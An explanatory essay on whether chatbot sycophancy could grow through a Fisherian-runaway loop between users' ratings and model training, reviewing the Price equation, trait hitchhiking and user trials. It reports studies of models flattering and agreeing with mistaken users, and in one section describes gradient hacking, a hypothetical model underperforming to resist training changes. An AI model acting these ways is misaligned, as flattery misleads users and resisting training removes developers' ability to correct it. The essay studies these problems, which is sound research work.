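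Exposure causes a runaway in Bailey and Moore's model, but copying the popular does not in Nakahashi's, because the choosers want different things. Bailey and Moore's females want a male with more of the trait than average, and exposure makes them want a larger difference. Nakahashi's choosers have a favourite level of the trait, and copying the popular moves that level towards the present average. So getting used to a flattering chatbot is not enough for a runaway. If a user rates a flattering answer seven out of ten in January and nine in March, she may only have become comfortable with the present amount of flattery. Stronger evidence would be that she now chose an even more flattering answer by a wider margin than before.

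### Do people choose the model they already like?

The other candidate is sorting, in which people who like a trait choose the model that has it, and their ratings then train that model. This resembles how mate choice in peafowl creates the genetic link between taste and trait, by bringing the two together.

Sorting can change the average taste among raters even if nobody changes their mind. The Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology, separates this effect from exposure:

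$$\Delta\bar{y} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, y)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta y)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $y$ is a person's taste, $\Delta y$ is the change in it, and $w$ is how many ratings the person gives in the next round for each rating in this one. The first term, the selection term, measures the effect of a change in who rates. The second, the transmission term, measures how much the remaining raters' tastes have changed.

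Suppose 100 raters each give one rating per round. Half prefer a model that agrees with 40% of their mistaken statements and half prefer 60%, so the average preference is 50%. The company releases a more agreeable version, and 20 people from the first group leave in annoyance. The average among the remaining 80 is now 52.5%. If using the new version also raises each remaining rater's preferred level by two points, the average becomes 54.5%. Sorting accounts for 2.5 points of the increase and exposure for the other two. A company that looked only at its average ratings would see an increase of 4.5 points and could easily conclude that its users had come to like agreement that much more.

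Sorting alone soon stops raising the average. Once everyone in the first group has left, the average is 60%, and it can't go higher unless people with more extreme tastes arrive or the remaining users change. In Lande's model, a female preference can keep growing because mutation keeps supplying new variation. For sorting to have the same effect among a chatbot's users, people with an ever stronger taste for flattery would have to keep joining.

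Sorting also doesn't spread a taste the way inheritance does. In peafowl, the success of long tails spreads the taste for them, but a successful flattering chatbot attracts new users who bring whatever tastes they already had. Growth may even make its average user less keen on flattery, if the first users were the people who liked it most. Sorting could still make two companies' models diverge, with one becoming warmer for people who like warmth and the other blunter for people who don't. But exposure seems necessary for the whole public's taste to follow the trait. Sorting may contribute by exposing the people who like flattery most to the most of it.

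### Rival explanations

Biologists have several other explanations for extravagant ornaments, and each has a counterpart in chatbots. All of them can explain why a trait grows, but they make different predictions about tastes.

Under the **sensory bias** theory, females already have a taste that males don't satisfy, and males evolve an ornament that exploits it. For example, a fish that feeds on orange fruit might also be drawn to males with orange spots. The counterpart in AI is fixed-taste amplification. People enjoyed being agreed with long before chatbots existed, and training may simply have made chatbots cater to that taste. If so, people who have never used a chatbot should like flattering answers about as much as heavy users do, provided the two groups are otherwise similar.

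For chatbots, the default should probably be to assume no link between users' preferences and models' traits until someone shows that one exists. Prum may be right that Fisher's process should be the null model for ornaments, but in that case mate choice produces the link between trait and preference without any further assumption.

Under the good-genes explanation, an ornament may indicate real quality. A male who has survived with a heavy tail is probably strong in other ways, and his chicks may inherit that strength. Agreement can indicate quality too. If a user is right 80% of the time, a model that never agrees with her is wrong at least 80% of the time. If a taste for flattery arose this way, it should decline when flattery stops indicating accuracy. Researchers could test this by giving people a model whose flattery is unrelated to its accuracy and telling them after each answer whether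 it was correct. If their liking for flattery persisted or grew, sensory bias or Fisher's process would fit better.

Nakahashi points out that a costly preference for a signal of quality can't evolve unless something keeps the signal reliable. This requirement makes the good-genes explanation weaker for chatbots than for birds. A sick peacock may struggle to grow a splendid tail, but a language model can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Even if confidence was once correlated with accuracy, training that rewards confidence can remove the correlation.

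*Chase-Away Sexual Selection* (Holland and Rice, 1998) explains exaggerated displays by a conflict between the sexes. A male display first exploits an existing bias in females and leads them to mate in ways that are bad for them. Females who are less attracted to the display then do better, so resistance spreads, and males need a more extreme display to get the same response. As in Fisher's runaway, trait and taste influence each other, but here females come to like any given amount of the trait less as the trait grows. If chatbots followed this pattern, users would gradually tire of "Great question!" and companies would train models to give stronger compliments.

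This need not contradict Bailey and Moore's finding that a negative effect of exposure slows a runaway, because the outcome depends on how users become resistant. If they stop caring whether an answer flatters them, more flattery brings no extra reward and the trait stops growing. If they still respond to flattery but need more of it, only strong praise earns a reward. Mild compliments get lower ratings than before in both cases, so researchers would also have to test stronger ones to tell whether the change will slow the trait or push it further.

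Chase-away is easy to confuse with a runaway because in both, the favourite amount of flattery could rise over time. In a runaway, experienced users like strongly flattering answers more than newcomers do, while in chase-away they like them less and need more flattery for the same effect. An experiment in which people only picked the best of several answers could miss this difference, because it wouldn't measure how much they enjoyed the one they picked.

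These explanations can also be true together or in sequence. Users' existing liking for agreement could make a model more agreeable at first, and exposure to the model could then strengthen that liking. Evidence of sensory bias therefore wouldn't rule out a later runaway.

### Fisherian runaway and gradient hacking

In *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd instead compares Fisherian runaway to gradient hacking, a hypothetical failure in which a trained model develops an internal goal and interferes with its own training to protect it. For instance, the model might perform worse whenever training moved it away from that goal, making a useful change look harmful. Kidd sees something similar in peacocks. A shorter tail would make a male more agile, but hens would be less likely to mate with him, so natural selection does not favour the shorter tail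 despite its benefit.

Kidd's answer to his title is still no, because no agent picks long tails as a goal. The preference may have begun by accident. He thinks the peacock better illustrates path-dependent search, in which a series of small steps, each an improvement at the time, can end badly because of where it began. This fits the biology well, since Lande (1981), in *Models of speciation by sexual selection on polygenic traits*, found that the outcome of a runaway depends critically on initial conditions and on the genetic variation in the population. Kidd also warns against assuming that a trait is useful or purposeful because it has become dominant in an AI system, which seems right for sycophancy too.

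In Kidd's comparison, the hens' choices stand for something that arises inside the model during training, whereas in the loop between users and models they stand for the choices of people outside it. Kidd also notes that, unlike evolution, stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a model in small steps, involves no population. This matters less in preference training, where raters or a reward model choose between many candidate answers, but it still means that training has no equivalent of the chicks that inherit a trait from one parent and a taste for it from the other.

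One commenter on Kidd's post couldn't see where the positive feedback comes from. Suppose a trait value of 0 is best for survival, and females currently favour a higher value. The commenter reasoned that if only mating success mattered, a female should favour the same value as other females, so that her sons would appeal to the next generation. But because survival matters too, she should favour a slightly lower value. That pulls the preference back towards 0, which is negative feedback.

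In this argument, the commenter looks for the preference that would benefit a female most, given what the others prefer. But in Lande's model, the preference changes only through its genetic link with the trait. The commenter leaves out this link, which amounts to setting $B$ to zero.

With the link included, the gap between the average favourite and the average tail can widen instead of closing, as it did for the raters in the first section whose favourite level rose twelve points for every ten the model rose. Because survival also pulls the tail back, runaway under absolute preferences requires the favourite to rise by more than $1 + \alpha$ units for each unit the tail grows.

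The commenter is right about every population below that threshold, and there may be many. The threshold also depends on the shape of the preference, which is how a female's chance of accepting a male changes with his trait. It is usually much lower if females always prefer a longer tail. Ritchie (1996), in *The shape of female mating preferences*, wrote that researchers had rarely measured this shape precisely, and found large differences in it between races of a single bushcricket species.

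Chatbot users have no genetic link to the model, so $\Psi$ has to take the place of $B/G$. If each user has a favourite amount of flattery, a runaway would require exposure to raise that amount by more than $1 + \alpha$ points for every point the model's flattery rises. Bailey and Moore's coefficient can't exceed 1, so within their range these users' tastes would settle, as the commenter expects. If users always prefer the more flattering of two answers, a much smaller effect of exposure could be enough.

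## Does training on ratings amplify traits that nobody asked for?

Training on ratings can amplify traits that nobody asked for, even if nobody's taste changes. If flattering answers tend to earn high rewards, training makes flattery more common, whether raters like the flattery itself or something that usually comes with it. It is less clear how much of the sycophancy in current models arose this way. A 2026 comparison of training stages found that most of it was already present before preference training began.

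### The Price equation for a training step

The Price equation separates the effects of sorting and exposure on raters' tastes, and it applies to models too. Soubki and colleagues derive it by treating a model's possible answers as a population. At training step $t$, each pair of a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$ has a probability $\Pr_t(x,a)$. It also has a trait score $s(x,a)$, which might be 1 if the answer agrees with a mistaken user and 0 if it doesn't. The model's trait level is the average score:

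$$T_t = \sum_{(x,a)} \Pr\nolimits_t(x,a)\, s(x,a)$$

A training step makes some answers more likely and others less likely. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which the step multiplies the probability of a particular pair. The new trait level is the average of $\omega s$ over the old model's answers. The average of $\omega$ itself is 1, since probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step. The change in the trait is therefore

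$$\Delta T = \mathrm{E}[\omega s] - \mathrm{E}[\omega]\,\mathrm{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Suppose a model agrees with 40% of users' mistaken statements, and one training step makes every agreeing answer 1.2 times as likely. The average of $\omega s$ is 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, so the model now agrees 48% of the time. The covariance is the increase, 0.08. This calculation doesn't depend on why the agreeing answers became more likely.

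The equation's transmission term, which captured the effect of exposure on raters, is zero when the trait is a property of the text, because a given answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

### Traits that hitchhike on a reward

Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the growth or decline of a trait that the reward doesn't target. They compare it to an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He bred silver foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

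They first simulated the effect in a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward. Some answers also had a trait that did not affect the reward. Although the rewards were the same in every run, the trait spread during training when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones.

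Their wrong-hint experiment, described in the first section, shows the effect in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Each question had four options, and the suggested answer was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. A control run had no suggestions. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model 512 test questions twice, suggesting a different wrong option each time, and compared how often it chose the first wrong option. The difference is 0 if the model ignores suggestions and 1 if it always copies them.

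Only the models whose suggestions had been right at least half the time learned to copy them. When suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, the measure stayed near zero. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a suggestion with 25% accuracy gains nothing over guessing, while copying one with 50% accuracy doubles the score. Copying was presumably also easier for such a small model to learn than multiplication. Once the model had learned to copy, it kept doing so even when every suggestion was wrong.

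A larger model that can do the arithmetic would gain much less from copying, so the effect may be smaller in commercial chatbots. But users are often right, so a developer who rewards only accuracy will still often reward agreement.

### Why the equation cannot forecast

In the wrong-hint experiment, the Price equation's estimates ended within 0.033 of the measured change. But calculating $\omega$ requires the new model's probabilities, so the researchers could apply the equation only after each training step. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them. A forecast would need the covariance at every future step, and training keeps changing it.

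In another experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on mathematical word problems and followed 15 features, which are patterns of activity inside the network. At the start, five features were more active in correct answers, five were less active in them, and five had almost no relationship with correctness. The first five generally became more active and the second five less active, as the starting correlations suggested, but those correlations didn't predict how far the changes would go. The changes levelled off after about three to five of the 20 training steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving.

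Lande's model can forecast because it adds the assumption that $G$ and $B$ stay constant. This made it possible to follow tail lengths for 100 generations in the earlier table. Soubki and colleagues cite a 1976 paper by Lande as an example of adding assumptions to make forecasts possible.

Constant variance is a poor assumption for a trait that an answer either has or lacks. If a share $p$ of answers have the trait, the variance is $p(1-p)$. For agreement with the user, this is 0.25 when half the answers agree, 0.0475 when 95% do, and zero when all do. If a model always agrees, raters have no disagreeing answers to choose, just as females have nothing to choose between when every male has the same tail.

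### When ratings favour agreement

A forecast becomes possible for one round of training if the rewards are known. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of preference training that seeks high rewards while staying close to the model it started from. It multiplies each answer's probability by

$$\omega = \frac{e^{\kappa r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\kappa$ is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards, and $Z$ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\kappa$.) Putting this into the Price equation gives their first theorem:

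$$\Delta T = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(s,\, e^{\kappa r}\big)$$

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the starting model and the rewards, so it can be calculated before training. The second theorem gives a simpler condition for gentle training. On a given prompt, agreement increases if answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward than those that correct the user.

When selection for reward is strong, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the averages. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a mistaken user and earn a reward of 1. Another 45% are dull corrections that earn 0, and 5% are superb corrections that earn 5. Corrections earn only 0.5 on average, so agreement looks better. If a reward model picks the better of two answers, it picks an agreeing one 70% of the time. If it picks the best of 50, it picks an agreeing one only about 8% of the time,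 because the 50 nearly always include a superb correction. Pushing harder for reward therefore doesn't always produce more sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues' third theorem gives the exact change in sycophancy for this kind of selection.

The remaining theorems about amplification show how the rewards depend on the raters' preferences. Each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer has log-odds that raters will prefer the agreeing one. If the average of these log-odds over all pairs is positive, a reward model that fits the raters' choices exactly will give agreeing answers the higher average reward. This also holds for an imperfect fit if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the error.

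However, agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other tenth are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but the reward model has to score the absurd ones very low to fit their win rate, which pulls the average below that of corrections.

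The same formulas show that a fixed taste can produce accelerating growth. Suppose raters always prefer an agreeing answer 60% of the time, a lead of about 0.4 in reward. If $\kappa$ is 1 and each round starts from the latest model, every round multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 1.5. A model that starts at 5% agreement rises to 7.3%, then 10.6%, then 15.1%. The steps grow until the eighth round, when the model passes 50%, and then shrink because fewer correcting answers remain.

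Someone who saw only the first eight rounds could easily mistake this for a runaway. The odds are a better guide than the percentages because, with a fixed taste and constant training pressure, the odds in this example grow by the same factor each round. That factor would increase if users were coming to like agreement more. It would also increase if the developers trained harder, so an outside observer would need to know about both the users' taste and the training pressure.

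### Do reward models favour agreement?

In an influential 2023 paper, *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, Sharma and colleagues argued that raters help cause sycophancy, drawing partly on the preference data described in the first section. The assistants they tested are now several generations old, so those measurements are mainly of historical interest.

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons. They took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a language model's first reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with the reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

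Training would encourage a mistake on that large share of prompts, but corrections scored higher on the other 60–70%. Whether training raises sycophancy overall depends on how large the score differences are and how often the model already agrees with the user on each kind of prompt.

Shapira and colleagues produced the two sets of answers by instructing the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. The supportive answers may also have been warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Perhaps the reward models favoured warmth, and agreement was a hitchhiker that scored well only because it accompanied warmth. Some prompts are also odd tests of accuracy. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and it is hard to say what a correction would be.

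The researchers next used a different language model and had a reward model pick the best of several answers. As the theory predicts, sycophancy increased with the number of candidates on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and decreased on the other prompts. The test isn't very demanding, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers, but it does show that the bias carries over from one model's answers to another's. In a separate comparison, a Llama 3 model was more sycophantic after preference training than before, but a single pair of models is little evidence about preference training in general.

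The choice of raters may matter too. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture, but have not tested, that if the second reason is important, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks from users, such as those OpenAI used in its April 2025 update, would be riskier than ratings from people who judge answers to someone else's prompts. This matters for the proposed loop because those clicks come from the same users whose tastes a chatbot might change.

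### Sycophancy at each stage of training

If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic just before it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, note that many researchers have blamed preference training but few have checked the earlier stages. They checked those stages in three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released versions from each stage of training.

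They used three benchmarks:

- **SycEval** challenges the model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. The challenges range from a plain contradiction to an invented academic citation, and the score is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
- **The opinion benchmark** gives the model a user's background and views, then asks it to take a side. A score of 50% is neutral.
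- **ELEPHANT** measures how far the model protects the user's self-image when giving personal advice, for example by validating the user's feelings or avoiding direct guidance.

The table shows the scores in per cent. Instruction tuning, which comes before preference training, trains a model on examples of good answers. The base model has had neither. After preference training, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through another stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. The final SmolLM3 is a merger of two earlier versions.

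| Benchmark | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
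| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine cases, the instruction-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points.

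The increase from instruction tuning was especially large for personal advice. OLMo 3 validated the user in 47% of its coherent answers to open-ended questions before instruction tuning and in 84% afterwards. People answering the same questions did so 19% of the time.

The nine cases are not independent. They involve only two main collections of preferences, because SmolLM3's developers reused Tülu 3's preference data. All three scores rose with OLMo 3's data, but only one of six rose with Tülu 3's.

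The ELEPHANT scores in the table leave out some large changes in how models answered posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Preference training raised the share of answers that avoided direct guidance from 67% to 83% for Tülu 3 and from 66% to 84% for OLMo 3. But the share of OLMo 3's answers that accepted the writer's framing fell from 88% to 71%.

The largest rise in the table after instruction tuning was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's opinion score. It came in the final stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers instead of training on preferences. This resembles the wrong-hint experiment, and hitchhiking is a plausible explanation, but Yang and colleagues did not test for it. The same kind of stage raised Tülu 3's opinion score by only 1.5 points, though that score was already 92%.

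### Sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, then scored samples of the data by how strongly each sample activated that direction. Instruction data and preference data had similar average scores. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many instruction examples, and in each model family the four highest-scoring datasets were all instruction data.

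These scores may not measure sycophancy well. The highest-scoring dataset for Tülu 3 consists of math problems about invented people, such as a Mr. Johnson who takes his children to the swimming pool. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named people and cheerful words. The scores may therefore partly reflect tone. Counting examples also assumes that each one influences the model equally in both stages, which may not be true.

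One result from the same analysis does support the usual explanation. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data scored higher than the rejected ones, so the data did select for whatever the direction measures, even though the benchmark scores often did not rise.

### How far this counts against the loop

The two papers are compatible. Under Shapira and colleagues' theorems, preference training can raise or lower sycophancy, depending on which answers earn high rewards, and their reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts. Yang and colleagues found both increases and decreases, roughly as expected from rewards like these.

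A runaway is still possible if sycophancy is already high before preference training. In Lande's model, the condition for runaway doesn't depend on how long the tails are at the start. A trait could come from ordinary text or instruction tuning and still begin to run away once users' ratings select for it. Whether it does depends on how much ratings increase the trait in each round and whether that increase changes users' taste.

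The study weakens the case for the loop on the first of these questions. If preference training lowers agreement as often as it raises it, we can't safely assume that ratings generally make models more agreeable. Ratings like these would do little to drive a loop, even if exposure strongly affected users' tastes.

But these models are a poor stand-in for a chatbot that learns from its own users. Yang and colleagues describe preference data in general as pairs of answers that people have compared, but they don't establish who labelled these datasets or whether any of the labels came from live users. If hired workers or other AI models chose the preferred answers, we can learn little from the study about the tastes of people who use chatbots every day. The study also follows each model through training only once, so it can't show what happens when people use a model for a year and then rate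 its successor. The models are fairly small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues warn that the results may not generalise to larger ones.

Yang and colleagues say that frontier models, the most capable commercial systems, generated a sizable part of the instruction data. Those models had already been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy that appears during instruction tuning may come from that earlier training at another company. The researchers cannot measure how much, because the companies don't publish their full training details.

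Earlier preference training is unlikely to explain all of the models' agreement with users, because the base models already agreed with users' stated opinions about 71–72% of the time. They probably learned this from the way people write, unless their pre-training text contained a lot of chatbot output.

Chatbots can inherit traits in a way that Lande's peafowl can't, because developers can train one model on another's answers. If users' ratings made one popular chatbot more agreeable, and other developers trained on its answers, the trait could spread to models whose developers had never collected a rating. Researchers studying those models would then find the trait in the instruction data and might wrongly conclude that users' preferences had nothing to do with it.

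To separate the two sources, researchers could train two copies of the same base model, one on instruction data written only by people and the other on a preference-trained chatbot's answers to the same prompts. If both copies were equally sycophantic, earlier preference training would be an unlikely source. If the second were much more sycophantic, older ratings would partly explain the high sycophancy scores found before preference training.

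## Do people's tastes move toward the models they use?

Fisherian runaway requires users' tastes to change, wherever a model's sycophancy first came from. It is easy to overstate the evidence that they do, because people can mistake any of three findings for a change of taste:

1. **Liking.** A user tries a flattering model and a blunt one for the first time, and prefers the flattering one.
2. **Influence.** A user discusses a quarrel with the flattering model and becomes surer that she was right.
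3. **Change of taste.** After a month with the flattering model, a user prefers flattering answers by a wider margin than she did before.

A runaway between users and models depends on Bailey and Moore's coefficient $\Psi$, which corresponds only to a change in users' tastes. For fixed-taste amplification, it is enough that users like a model's output, and the model's influence on them may matter a great deal for other reasons.

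Most of the relevant experiments are very recent. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the sycophancy evaluations it reviewed explicitly measured how people perceive the behaviour.

### One conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants who wanted advice about conflicts with others. Their 2025 preprint covered two of these experiments, with 1,604 participants.

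In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified for some participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for others. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right, and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions.

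This is good evidence of liking and influence, but not of a change of taste. People's stated intention to return comes closest, but someone who had always enjoyed agreement would give the same answer. Also, the comparison was with a model that told people they were wrong, so part of the difference may be dislike of being told that. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because they found people often took "neutral" answers as approval.

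In another experiment, the same researchers gave 801 people written replies about an imagined conflict, and told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People who thought an AI had written it trusted it less and rated it lower, but it affected their judgment about as much as it affected the others'. So a change in a user's opinions doesn't reliably indicate a change in what she likes.

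In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people chat briefly with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, then pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic model 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. The participants had only just started using the models, so their choices show which model they liked, not whether using it changed their tastes.

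### Three or four weeks

Two recent trials randomly assigned people to different models for several weeks, as in the experiment proposed in the first section, but neither had everyone rate the same answers afterward.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied "relationship-seeking", which means behaving like a friend instead of a tool. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows a personal interest in the user. They controlled this trait with a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity to make it friendlier or subtracted to make it colder. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a Llama model, with steering strengths from −1 to +1. Participants talked to their version for five to ten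 minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation.

In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendlier versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the colder ones had risen by 0.19.

People seem to have grown used to their model, whether it was charming or dull at first. Ratings did not rise in both groups, as they would have if people simply came to like whatever they used. A company that trained on ratings from experienced users would therefore see a smaller advantage for friendliness than one that trained on first impressions, so the trait would grow more slowly.

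But people can want something more while liking it less. After the month, people who had used friendlier versions scored 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale of how inclined they were to seek AI companionship, after adjusting for their answers at the start. They were also 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session with the AI, and friendliness had no detectable effect on their interest in companionship a month later. So the increase seems to require repeated use.

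Kirk and colleagues found that 45% of participants came to like and want their model more, while 23% came to want it more but like it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one extra person fell into the second group.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a change of taste. A company that trained on return visits instead of ratings might see demand grow with exposure. However, the question was about wanting AI companionship, and someone could want more of it without wanting a friendlier companion. A positive $\Psi$ would mean a stronger preference for friendliness itself, and here the ratings moved in the opposite direction.

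Participants in the trial found moderate friendliness, at a strength of 0.5, the most appealing, and the strongest setting put them off. People therefore seem to have a favourite level, which makes a runaway much harder than if they always preferred the friendlier model. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that friendliness was rising, with the median 2025 model at about 0.28. If people's favourite stayed at 0.5, training could raise friendliness to about that level and then stop. Each participant used only one strength, so the trial can't show whether a month at 1.0 would raise a person's favourite from 0.5 to, say, 0.7.

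The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues tested sycophancy more directly. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or used no model. People with the sycophantic model felt more understood by it from the start, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral model. No other rating that people gave after each session increased, and their certainty and mood stayed flat or fell slightly.

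The growth in feeling understood is some evidence for a positive $\Psi$. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the same kind of feeling declined in every group, and fastest with the friendlier versions of the model. The two trials differed in country, model and topics. They also varied different traits, but the traits are related, since Kirk and colleagues found that making their model friendlier also made it much more sycophantic on standard tests.

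By the end of the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic model were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. It narrowed early and stayed there, so much of the difference may just reflect what people liked about the model from the first few sessions.

They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic model would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. The time they spent with other people did not detectably change.

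Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI may raise the standard by which people judge each other. If it also raises their standard for other chatbots, a neutral answer that seemed fine before the trial might seem cold afterwards. Users' taste for flattery could then grow because they liked the alternatives less, even if they enjoyed their own flattering model no more than before. The researchers could have tested this by giving everyone the three-model choice at the end of the three weeks, but they gave it to different people after brief chats.

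### Two years of growing use

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described how they wanted AI to behave, then rated models' answers to their own prompts, for a dataset called PRISM. In 2025, 530 of them took part in a follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19% to 2%.

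The participants' stated preferences hardly changed. When the researchers showed people their written answers from 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted. Only requests for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50%. If two years of much heavier use had transformed people's tastes, we might expect a larger change.

There are two reasons to be cautious, though. People probably find it easy to agree with their own earlier statement when they are shown it. What people say they want can also differ from what they reward. Someone might ask for honesty in both years and still give the highest ratings to the model that praises them.

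The 2025 ratings suggest that many people do something like this. The researchers had trained two versions of a small Llama model on the 2023 ratings, one of them adjusted for each individual. They compared these with the original model and with versions that received information about the user in their instructions. Participants talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which, and preferred the two trained on ratings. On ten-point scales, those two also scored about half a point higher on sycophancy and 0.6 points higher on relationship-seeking than the others.

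After controlling for length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating about 2.3 points higher out of 100, and each extra point of relationship-seeking with a rating 1.1 points higher. Specific, tailored content was associated with a larger increase of 4.9 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which people reward a trait, training amplifies it, and people reward it again.

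This is better evidence for the first half of the loop than the mixed results from Yang and colleagues' open models, since these ratings came from people judging answers to their own questions. But it fits fixed-taste amplification just as well. The participants rated new conversations with new models in 2025, so we can't tell from the two years' scores whether they had come to like sycophancy more.

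### Feedback within a conversation

PRISM-X also tested whether sycophancy spreads between a user and a model during a conversation. An AI grader scored each turn for sycophancy from 1 to 10. For users, sycophancy meant praising the model excessively, agreeing with it without good reason or seeking its validation. The researchers then checked whether a high score for either side predicted a higher score on the other side's next turn, after allowing for the other side's own previous score. They did this for people and for simulated users, which were copies of GPT-4o playing the role of each participant.

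| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| User's average sycophancy | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| User's average relationship-seeking | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Effect of model's sycophancy on user's next turn | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| Effect of user's sycophancy on model's next turn | +0.151 | −0.084 |
| Effect of model's relationship-seeking on user's next turn | +0.074 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| Effect of user's relationship-seeking on model's next turn | +0.139 | −0.084 |

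In conversations with people, both traits reinforced each other, but weakly. If the model becomes one point more sycophantic, the user's next turn becomes 0.057 points more sycophantic. This makes the model's next turn about 0.009 points more sycophantic (0.057 × 0.151), less than 1% of the original increase. These are correlations from ordinary conversations, so some of the effect may come from the topic. For example, a cheerful topic may make both sides effusive.

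The table records what users wrote, and a user can return a compliment without wanting more compliments. Even a much stronger effect would therefore be evidence only that the model influenced what users wrote, not that it changed their tastes. The conversations also lasted minutes, and nobody retrained the model between turns, so the loop within them is separate from the one in which users' ratings shape new versions of the model.

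The results from simulated users are a reason for caution about using them in place of real people to study the larger loop. Simulated users ranked the four models' popularity in almost the same order as people did. But when they held their own conversations, they picked the individual participant's favourite model only 32% of the time, against 25% by chance. They also got the direction of feedback wrong. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so on its next turn, whereas with people the loop slightly reinforces itself. A researcher who tested the loop with such users might wrongly conclude that it corrects itself.

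### Borrowed words

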